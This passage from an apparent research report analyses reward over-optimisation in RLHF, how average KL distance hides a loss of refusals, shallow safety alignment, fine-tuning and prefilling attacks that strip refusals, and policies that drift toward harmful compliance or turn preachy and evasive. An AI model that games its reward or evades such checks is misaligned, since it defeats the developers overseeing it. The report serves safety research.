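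*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The paper calls a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". In the worked example the value changes direction twice, so the example must break those conditions. These changes happen because the total combines ordinary requests, where the value only rises, with harmful requests, where it only falls.

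The example also reproduces the near-linear relation between reward and d that Bai and colleagues saw in real training runs. Since the KL distance is β²/2, the reward on ordinary requests is √2 × d, which is linear in d. In the real runs, policies of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines when the same reward models were used to train and evaluate them. Bai and colleagues suggested that training in the linear range might only make the policy favour things it could already do, rather than teach it new skills, though they called the distinction subtle and perhaps ill-defined. Harmful compliance would fit that description, since the reference policy already complies occasionally. A linear rise in reward is not evidence that the policy is still improving, because in the example the reward keeps rising linearly while overall quality peaks and then falls.

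### A stand-in for human judgement

To find the peak, a developer needs to measure the gold reward at many points in a run, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. Their gold reward was the output of the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

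The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods, and two simple curves in d fitted it well:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

This report uses a and b for the two coefficients that Gao and colleagues call α and β, because β is already the optimisation strength here. The values of a and b differ between the methods. A larger a means more real improvement for each unit of d, and a larger b means the curve bends down sooner.

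The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Gao and colleagues don't expect the RL formula to hold near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. The best-of-N formula has stronger support, since they chose it after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

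Larger proxies had a smaller b in both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

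Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, using the formula for the optimal policy to turn its probabilities into implied rewards. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three such methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They repeated the training at seven penalty weights and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset. As the penalty got weaker, the win rate rose and then fell. The RL curve from Gao and colleagues fitted this pattern well, and a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Most runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation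 when trained with IPO, one of the three methods.

None of these peaks measures harm. The gold model came from the InstructGPT project, whose labellers put helpfulness first, so it may itself have had a positive reward gap on harmful requests. In that case, a policy could have become more harmful while its gold reward was still rising. Gao and colleagues list the mismatch between labels and what people want as the main thing their setup doesn't capture. Their curves are good evidence about what happens when a reward model learns imperfectly from comparisons, but not about a quality that the comparisons never recorded.

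### How errors turn a gain into a loss

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then comes, on average, with this much extra gold reward:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of error)

If the error has a third of the gold reward's variance, three quarters of each point the policy gains in score is a gain in gold reward. The policy is always worse than its score suggests, but its quality doesn't fall as the score rises.

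This can change when extreme errors are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum when the error follows a power law, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian does. If the error's tail is thicker than the gold reward's, the proxy and gold rewards become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores, and selecting harder on the proxy lowers quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate stage, as the tail gets heavier, where the correlation shrinks to zero and more optimisation has no effect on quality.

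Gao and colleagues instead expect that quality fell in their experiments mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike the typical ones the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would learn to reward length, and would keep rewarding it even when the extra words no longer helped.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado stirring up winds full of sharp debris, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a pothole, which had a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward that had recovered to 0.55. The gold reward rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many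 questions.

Errors of this kind could raise or lower compliance with harmful requests. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more of these responses until the training run collapsed. Refusals often contain an apology, so that error would probably have lowered harmful compliance and made the model somewhat less useful. To raise harmful compliance, an error would have to make the reward model score a compliant response the way it normally scores a refusal. A response that opens with a warning and then supplies the instructions might receive such a score.

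### Checking one reward model against another

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

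The check works because the two reward models make different mistakes, and optimisation exploits only one model's mistakes. It misses any mistake they share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If neither half of the data contains comparisons on harm, both models will probably favour compliance and keep agreeing as the policy becomes more harmful. This is an inference, but it fits Tanwar and Atanasova's results. Their helpful-only reward models almost unanimously preferred dangerous answers, so agreement among them would have been no evidence of safety.

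People can catch shared mistakes, but their judgements also need some interpretation. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of Bai and colleagues' final policies, the policies had improved much less than the reward model predicted. A good part of this shortfall came from a difference in setting rather than from inflated scores. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies, and the reward model itself gave lower scores on those.

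Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can also delay the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward on the RL curve by b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The calculation concerns errors in learning the gold reward, and retraining can only correct errors on the kinds of requests in the new data. More rounds without red-teaming, like the last one that Bai and colleagues ran, would therefore make the reward a better measure of helpfulness but would not fix its blind spot on harmful requests.

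### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons as well, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Up to a constant factor, the largest gain in gold reward that a policy can attain is

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

K is the KL budget, the largest KL distance the developer allows. M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. So pM is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to that prompt.

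The law treats training as picking the best of several random draws. If n responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, the best beats the average by about σ√(2 ln n). A KL budget of K nats lets a policy do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses. The comparisons also set a limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about the rest. The lower of the two limits applies.

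When the KL budget K is the lower of the two limits, a policy can gain at most σ√2 × d. This is the straight line again, and the Gaussian reward in the worked example reaches it exactly. Bai and colleagues guessed in 2022 that their straight line might be such an upper bound. Once K exceeds ln(pM), a larger budget brings no further gain. The formula gives only an upper bound, so it can't predict how far quality will fall if the developer keeps optimising.

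Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy size, √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, ln M for 99.0%, and M for 57%. The first two were statistically indistinguishable. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit clearly better than ln M, at least with noise-free labels.

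Returns to data diminish steeply under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. However, the experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 of them, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to a thousand in the largest. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and reweighting existing samples by exp(βr), and they leave tests with human labels and with RL training to future work.

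None of these experiments looked at harmful requests separately, so applying the law to them is an inference. Suppose only 300 of 300,000 comparisons bear on requests near the boundary between what the assistant should answer and what it should refuse. If the formula applies as written, the data can support a KL budget of about 12.6 nats on ordinary requests, but only 5.7 near the boundary. Average quality depends mostly on ordinary requests, because they are far more common. If the policy moved about as far on both kinds of request, a developer who trained until average quality peaked could therefore exceed the smaller budget near the boundary.

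This may be too pessimistic, because reward models generalise. Comparisons about other requests can teach a reward model something about borderline ones, which means a larger p in the formula. Also, the threshold of 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found applied to a reward model's whole dataset, so it doesn't follow that 2,000 of them must be about borderline requests.

But generalisation can also make things worse than the formula allows. Aouad and colleagues assume that a response outside the comparisons is, on average, neither better nor worse than any other, so missing data only wastes optimisation. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, however, learned a specific wrong lesson about dangerous requests from helpfulness comparisons. With few comparisons near the boundary to correct that lesson, the policy would drift towards compliance there rather than merely stop improving.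 If there were no such comparisons, the reward would leave harm out entirely instead of measuring it badly.

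## What KL distance misses, and the limits of a KL penalty

Developers report KL distance as an average over many prompts, most of them harmless, so a policy can start complying with most harmful requests while the average hardly changes. The KL penalty applies to each prompt separately, but at the strength Bai and colleagues used, it is far too weak to preserve a refusal when complying earns even slightly more reward.

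### Estimating the distance

The exact KL distance on a prompt is a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to compute. Developers instead estimate it by averaging the logarithm in its definition over a sample of the policy's responses. A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Developers then average the estimates over prompts. Bai and colleagues used the samples their policies produced during training, so their figures describe only the prompts in the training mix.

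Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but noisy. It can even be negative, although the true distance never is. Suppose compliance with a harmful request has risen from 1% to 10% and nothing else has changed. A sampled refusal contributes ln(0.90/0.99), or −0.10 nats, and a sampled compliant answer ln(0.10/0.01), or 2.3 nats. The true distance is 0.14 nats, but nine samples in ten give a small negative number.

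Many training libraries use a formula that John Schulman proposed in 2020, r − 1 − ln r, where r is the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. Its average is still the KL distance, and it is never negative. In the example, a refusal contributes 0.005 nats and a compliant answer 1.4, so the nine samples in ten that are refusals still show almost no change. Amini and colleagues found that the variance of this formula can be unbounded. Their own estimator compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one the policy sampled. The models compute these probabilities anyway, so the added precision needs no extra model runs. If the choice between complying and refusing came down to one token, this estimator would give the full 0.14 nats even from a sampled refusal. Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews,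 so applying it to refusals is an extrapolation.

### Harmful requests in the average

Even a precise estimate of the average KL is a poor measure of change on harmful requests. In the log-odds example, raising compliance from 1% to 60% on a harmful prompt produces a KL of about 2.1 nats. If such prompts make up 1% of the mix, the average rises by 0.021 nats. Raising compliance to 100% produces a KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and raises the average by 0.046. In a run with an average KL of 50 nats, well within the usual range for Bai and colleagues, a complete loss of refusals would account for less than a thousandth of the total.

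The figure of 4.6 nats applies if the policy keeps the reference policy's distribution over compliant answers. If the policy also narrows to the best 1% of them, the switch adds another 4.6 nats, which would still raise the average by less than 0.1 nats.

A harmless change can add far more KL distance than a harmful one. If the reference policy opened one answer in 20 with a friendly greeting and the trained policy always does, that adds 3 nats on every prompt, about 140 times as much as the move to 60% compliance. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL distance without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour and add little KL distance. They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance than best-of-N for the same optimisation, so they advise against using KL distance to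 compare methods.

Sampling noise would hide the signal from harmful prompts anyway. In the worked example with a Gaussian reward, the logarithm for a single response at β = 5 has a standard deviation of 5 nats. Averaging over a batch of 256 prompts leaves a standard error of about 0.31 nats, roughly 15 times the 0.021 nats the developer would be trying to detect. About one such batch in 13 would contain no harmful prompts.

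Measuring KL distance separately on a fixed set of harmful prompts removes the dilution. But a developer with such a set can also count the compliant answers, which is more informative because a rise in KL distance might only mean that the policy has reworded its refusals.

### Where the distance lies within a response

The change that separates refusing from complying can also be small within a single response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the open models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after their developers' safety training. They used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. At each token of those answers, they measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of each model's two versions. It was much higher over the first few tokens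 than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained version continued it much as the version without safety training would have.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama, began its answers to 96.1% of the instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the version without safety training to start its answer with one of several refusal phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also made the safety-trained models start with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

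They explain that in RLHF this happens because the policy trains on its own samples. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can't penalise the text that would follow such an opening.

A fine-tuning attack shows how quickly the openings of responses can change. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate 100 harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six. Again, the KL divergence from the original model was largest at the first tokens. Training on harmful answers is a much more direct push than a helpfulness reward, so these speeds don't carry over to RLHF. But RLHF can probably also remove refusals without much change to the rest of the model's behaviour. Spread over 325 tokens, the length of one Llama refusal that Qi and colleagues quote, 2.1 nats is about 0.006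 nats per token.

Later papers disagree about whether this concentration is inevitable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) is among those that treat it as built in. It argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals under supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, partly because every later token depends on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result by assuming that a response tends to continue the way it began. Under that assumption, updates barely affect the probabilities of later tokens, whatever the training objective.

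Training commonly changes mainly the first tokens of a response, but some methods have produced deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as much on average across three models. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess the request before it answers. The divergence due to training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts.

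Deeper safety training doesn't make the average KL distance much better at detecting a switch from refusal to compliance on harmful prompts. For a complete switch, the KL distance on a harmful prompt is minus the logarithm of the reference policy's compliance rate, however that distance is spread over the tokens. If deeper training cut the rate to one in a million, the switch would add 13.8 nats on each harmful prompt, but only 0.14 nats to the average if 1% of prompts were harmful.

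### The penalty in practice

Making harmful prompts rarer in the training mix does not weaken a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. A harmful prompt that makes up 1% of the mix has 1% of the weight in both the reward and the KL distance, so the trade-off on that prompt is the same as if it were the only one. The outcome depends on the size of the coefficient, λ, relative to the reward gap between complying and refusing. With the λ of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, raising compliance from 1% to 100% incurs a penalty of only 0.0046 points of reward. Their penalty therefore gave refusals almost no protection, and a gap of 0.01 points was enough to overturn nearly all of them at the optimum.

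Dilution does matter if the developer sets a target for the average distance and adjusts λ to meet it, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes as common practice. Ordinary prompts then determine λ almost entirely. In the worked example, a target of about 12.4 nats leads to β = 5 and 60% compliance with harmful requests. Keeping compliance at 1% on each of those requests would lower the average distance by only 0.021 nats.

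Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty improves the trade-off between gold reward and KL distance. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several penalty weights. At any given KL distance, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty weight, but the proxy reward was higher with a penalty. They therefore left the penalty out of all their other RL experiments, though they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

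In those runs, the penalty worked like *early stopping*, or ending the training run before the gold reward falls. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter KL distance, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. With either method, the developer needs some measure of true quality to decide where to stop. PPO's own limit on the size of each update also slowed the growth in KL distance. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues didn't know why.

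The equivalence concerns average gold reward, so it may not hold for harmful requests. In the equation Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO, compliance rises slowly when refusal is nearly certain. A run that stops early may end during this slow start, while a penalised run that continues to its optimum has time to get past it. Early stopping could therefore preserve more refusals at the same average KL distance, though nobody measured this in these experiments.

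How the penalty is implemented also matters. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of estimating KL distance, the plain logarithm and Schulman's formula, and two places to put the estimate. A developer can subtract it from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, or add it directly to the training loss, as in GRPO. Of the four combinations, only the plain logarithm in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. The plain logarithm in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the plain logarithm in the loss was often unstable, and Schulman's formula in the reward made training collapse.

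The GRPO version, with Schulman's formula in the loss, was stable but does not optimise the intended objective. Its average gradient at each token is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. In the log-odds example, if compliance and refusal are a single token choice and the rewards are left unscaled, compliance settles at 10% instead of 2.7% at β = 1, and at 80% instead of 60% at β = 5. At β = 10 it settles lower than intended, at 90% instead of 99.6%, because the swapped divergence heavily penalises a policy for abandoning something the reference policy usually did. The same λ can therefore restrain the policy more or less, depending on the implementation.

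### Rewards with heavy tails

If a reward has the kind of heavy tail described earlier, the KL distance puts no limit on how far the average score can rise. Suppose that under the reference policy a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses and average 1,500. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains about 1.5 points of average reward at a KL distance of 0.013 nats. A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in a million responses gains the same amount at a distance of less than 0.00003 nats.

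If those scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy is no better than before, since 999 responses in 1,000 are what the reference policy would have written. The main theorem of *Catastrophic Goodhart* uses this construction, which works for any target reward and any KL distance above zero.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A training run can't reinforce a response it never samples, and it may never sample one that occurs once in a billion times. The researchers think it more likely that reward and KL distance would both keep growing as the penalty weakens.

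They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for random text and for samples from Llama-7B-chat mostly followed an approximate bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that a policy could exploit with only a small increase in KL divergence. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Stronger search methods might find worse cases, and future reward models may behave differently. Capping the reward rules out this failure but may make the reward less accurate where very large values are justified.

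The researchers prove that if the proxy's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no maximum. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. The researchers think the most likely explanation for Gao's result is that the errors were not independent of quality, and that the features the proxy overrated tended to make responses worse.

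The heavy-tail result is about a reward that measures quality badly. It does not explain a broad rise in harmful compliance, because the exploit it describes needs only a few strange responses. The log-odds example had only two possible scores, so it had no tail.

### What a penalty can guarantee

KL distance always puts some limit on harmful compliance, because a compliance rate is bounded, while the score may not be. The KL distance on a prompt is at least as large as the distance for the choice between complying and refusing. For example, if compliance with a harmful prompt started at 1% and the KL distance on that prompt is no more than 0.14 nats, compliance can't have passed 10%.

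The average KL distance gives a much weaker guarantee, because the model might have changed only on harmful prompts. If these are 1% of the mix, the average would have to stay below about 0.0014 nats to guarantee the same 10% limit. Bai and colleagues give 100 nats as the upper end of their typical range, which is roughly 70,000 times as large.

A strong penalty does stop the drift. With a reward gap of one point and a starting rate of 1%, keeping compliance at or below 2% requires a β of no more than 0.70, or a λ of at least 1.4, which is about 1,400 times the coefficient Bai and colleagues used. In the worked example, the policy then gains 0.70 points of helpfulness, compared with 2.5 at the peak of overall value. A gap of two points would halve both the permitted β and the gain. The developer also has to know the gap to choose λ, and must start from a reference policy that refuses reliably,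 because the penalty also preserves that policy's mistakes.

A KL penalty also helps keep the policy's text fluent, and Shah and colleagues found that it can stabilise training when samples come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. These are reasons to keep the penalty, but they are not evidence that it protects refusals.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that a strong KL penalty also holds the policy back from good responses, because it takes no account of where the reward model is reliable. They divided the responses from RLHF runs according to whether every token was plausible given the reward model's training data. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when every token was plausible, but on only 58.1% otherwise. Their method gives implausible tokens the lowest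 possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

A KL penalty addresses errors that grow as responses become unfamiliar. It would not restore a missing preference for refusal, because a reward model trained only on helpfulness can favour a dangerous answer made up entirely of familiar tokens. Qi and colleagues targeted refusals more directly by limiting how far fine-tuning could move the probabilities of a response's first tokens, which reduced the success of fine-tuning attacks. In helpfulness training, the same constraint would also slow useful changes to how answers begin, unless the developer applied it only to harmful requests. The developer would then need to know which requests are harmful, and could also build that information into the objective itself.

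## Harmful compliance measured across helpfulness training

If the reward gap on harmful requests is positive and a policy is trained on such requests, its harmful compliance should rise during training. To test this, researchers need a reward learned from helpfulness alone, harmful requests among the training prompts, and measurements at several checkpoints. A 2022 Anthropic experiment had all three, and its helpful-only policy became more harmful during training. A 2024 OpenAI experiment had no harmful requests among its training prompts, and its helpful-only policy became safer.

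### A run that became more harmful

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A language model picks the less harmful of two responses according to a short list of written principles, and its choices replace those of red-teamers in the reward model's training data. They compared this method with ordinary RLHF in four runs on 52-billion-parameter models. One run used a helpful-only reward. A second, combined run used a reward learned from human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness. The other two used human comparisons for helpfulness and the language model's comparisons for harmlessness.

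All four runs used the same training prompts, about 674,000 red-team prompts and 610,000 ordinary requests, so the helpful-only policy was trained extensively on harmful requests. The runs also used the training settings from Anthropic's April 2022 paper, including a KL penalty far too weak to preserve refusals.

The team measured harm using ratings from an earlier red-teaming project, in which crowdworkers had scored the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4. They trained a language model to predict this rating from the full conversation, applied it to 64 hand-picked red-team prompts that were not in the training set, and averaged the predictions over 256 responses to each prompt. The 16,384 responses were enough to remove most of the sampling noise, but 64 prompts can cover only a small part of what people might ask.

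The helpful-only policy's harmfulness score rose during training, while the scores of the other three policies fell. The helpful-only run is best compared with the combined run, because both started from a pretrained model and differed mainly in whether the reward included harmlessness comparisons. The other two runs started from a model that had already learned from less harmful, revised responses. The team's explanation for the rise is that the helpful-only policy was probably becoming more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax.

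The paper also has evidence about the sign of the reward gap. The team had a helpful-only policy answer red-team prompts and then revise each answer four times to remove harmful content. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, for example, the policy gave practical tips, then advised against theft and suggested food banks in its first revision. With each round of revision, average scores rose under a reward model trained on human harmlessness comparisons but fell under one trained on helpfulness comparisons. Less harmful responses to harmful requests therefore tended to earn less helpfulness reward, as they would if the gap were positive. This does not measure the gap directly, because a revision need not be a refusal.

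Including harm in the reward made the policies preachy rather than compliant when the team trained them for too long on the language model's harmlessness comparisons. The policies over-optimised an imperfect measure of harm, and became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most red-team responses.

### How far the harmfulness score can be trusted

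The team warns that the 0–4 score may be poorly calibrated because each crowdworker had a personal standard for success. These differences can't easily explain why one run's score rose while another's fell, since one scoring model rated every checkpoint, but they make the size of the change hard to interpret. The score is also an average, so it can rise because more responses comply or because the compliant responses become more harmful.

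The starting model is a bigger problem because it was only pretrained, with no training in following instructions or refusing them. Its answer to a harmful request may get a low score because it is rambling or off the point. Helpfulness training teaches the policy to answer questions well, so part of the rise could reflect greater competence rather than greater willingness to comply. The combined run also learned to follow instructions and its score fell, so competence doesn't make a rise inevitable. But the experiment can't show how much each factor contributed to the rise in the helpful-only run.

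A pretrained model also rarely refuses to begin with, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about how quickly a helpfulness reward would reduce refusals in a safety-trained model. In theory, training is slow at first when a model refuses almost every time, but this policy probably refused far too rarely at the start for that to apply.

Finally, the crowdworkers rated how successful an attack seemed, not whether the answer would work. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant gives fabricated advice to use an app called VeryEasyHack. Such a response could get a high harmfulness score without giving any real help.

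### Why crowdworkers' ratings fell in both RLHF runs

The team also had crowdworkers judge the policies directly by choosing between responses from two models at each turn of a conversation. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of various models, and converted the choices into Elo ratings.

Elo ratings come from chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that the higher-rated player wins, and only differences between ratings have meaning. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula with different units, so a lead of one reward point corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

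In the later stages of training, the helpful-only policy's harmlessness rating fell, consistent with the rise in its harmfulness score. The combined policy's harmlessness rating also fell, even though its harmfulness score was improving.

Bai and colleagues suspect that evasion was the cause. The combined policy increasingly gave canned refusals, but the crowdworkers were told that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained what was wrong with it. The combined reward had probably taught the policy to be evasive, because its comparisons came from an earlier period when evasive answers tended to win.

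The harmlessness rating therefore fell for different reasons in the two runs. A developer who looked only at this rating could have concluded that both policies were becoming more willing to help with harmful requests.

The same change of instructions affects comparisons with the April 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues. In that study, crowdworkers compared finished policies trained for helpfulness alone with policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using a 52-billion-parameter starting model as the reference point. The policies trained for both were very helpful and much less harmful than the helpful-only ones.

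In *Constitutional AI*, the difference in harmlessness ratings between the helpful-only policy and the combined policy was much smaller. The team attributes this mainly to new instructions that penalised evasion, which lowered the combined policy's rating and raised the helpful-only policy's. They had also changed their source of crowdworkers. The size of the difference therefore depends partly on whether raters treat a canned refusal as the best response to a harmful request or as a poor one.

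The April comparison also doesn't show that the helpful-only policy got worse during training, since the finished policies could differ only because harmlessness data made the other one safer. The harmfulness scores in *Constitutional AI* are stronger evidence of drift because they track the same policy through training.

### A run that became safer

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a helpful-only policy as a baseline for a method that adds safety rules to the reward. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of helpful conversations, then trained it with PPO against a helpful-only reward. The helpful-only data contained nothing relevant to safety, and neither the comparisons used to train the reward model nor the PPO prompts included requests for unsafe content.

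They tested the policies on 1,338 prompts about erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and used a language model to check the responses for disallowed content. In their medium-sized model, 71.1% of responses were free of disallowed content after supervised fine-tuning, and 84.9% after PPO. The unsafe share therefore fell from 28.9% to 15.1%, a drop of about five standard errors. (These figures come from an appendix table in which two column headings appear to be swapped. Read as printed, the table would contradict the main text, which describes the PPO model as safer.)

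The policy became safer without refusing much more often in general. Its refusal rate on acceptable prompts rose from 2.7% to 4.4%, a change small enough to be noise. For the most serious requests, OpenAI's rules prescribed a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. The policy didn't learn this style of refusal, which made up 0.0% of responses both before and after PPO.

Mu and colleagues suggest that the helpful-only data encouraged politeness, which may be correlated with safety. This is plausible for hate speech, since a polite assistant writes fewer insults, but less convincing for criminal advice, because a courteous answer can still contain full instructions. The published averages combine the four subjects, so they can't show whether politeness helped with only some kinds of request.

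The reward gap may better explain why the policy didn't get worse. Before training, the team scored ideal refusals, flawed refusals and answers with disallowed content in response to requests that called for a firm refusal. The helpful-only reward model's scores didn't distinguish between them, so its reward gap on these requests was probably close to zero. By contrast, Tanwar and Atanasova's small helpful-only reward models almost always scored the dangerous answer higher.

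A gap near zero would explain why PPO didn't push the model towards compliance, but it wouldn't explain the improvement. PPO never sampled answers to harmful requests, so the improvement must have carried over from training on other requests, perhaps through politeness.

The team also tried adding safety examples to the supervised stage only. Before PPO, the resulting model gave responses free of disallowed content 89.7% of the time. After PPO with the helpful-only reward, it was moderately safer than the helpful-only baseline (84.9%) but less safe than a policy whose reward included the safety rules (94.5%). Its final score was therefore roughly where it started, which suggests that PPO against this reward did not erase what the model had learned from the examples.

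These results cover only the beginning and end of training. Mu and colleagues averaged five checkpoints from near the end of each PPO run to reduce noise, so harmful compliance could have fallen early and then started to rise without the average showing it.

A safer policy can still often produce disallowed content. The team sampled five responses from their large model, comparable in size to GPT-4, to each of 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. After helpful-only PPO, the team's own classifier found disallowed content in 31% of responses, a moderation model flagged 26%, and Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta, flagged 14%. For a policy trained with human safety data, all three figures were below 1.3%. The choice of classifier can more than double the measured rate for the helpful-only policy, so rates from different studies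 can't be compared directly.

### Toxicity under mixed preference data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found almost no net change in toxicity after preference training. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B, all open models with at most 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from the public Anthropic data. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained one copy of each resulting model with PPO and another with DPO.

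In the toxicity test, the models completed about 1,200 unfinished sentences that easily lead to toxic text, five times each. An automated detector scored the continuations, and the worst score for each sentence was recorded. Toxicity rose slightly after the imitation stage and fell again under PPO or DPO. The net change was probably within the margin of error.

The data suggest a simple explanation for this pattern. The detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. A model that imitates the chosen responses learns from the toxic ones among them. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and the rejected response was usually more toxic.

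This is weak evidence against the drift. The preference data covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the reward took harm into account. Toxic wording is also a poor measure of harmful compliance, because instructions for making a weapon may contain no offensive words.

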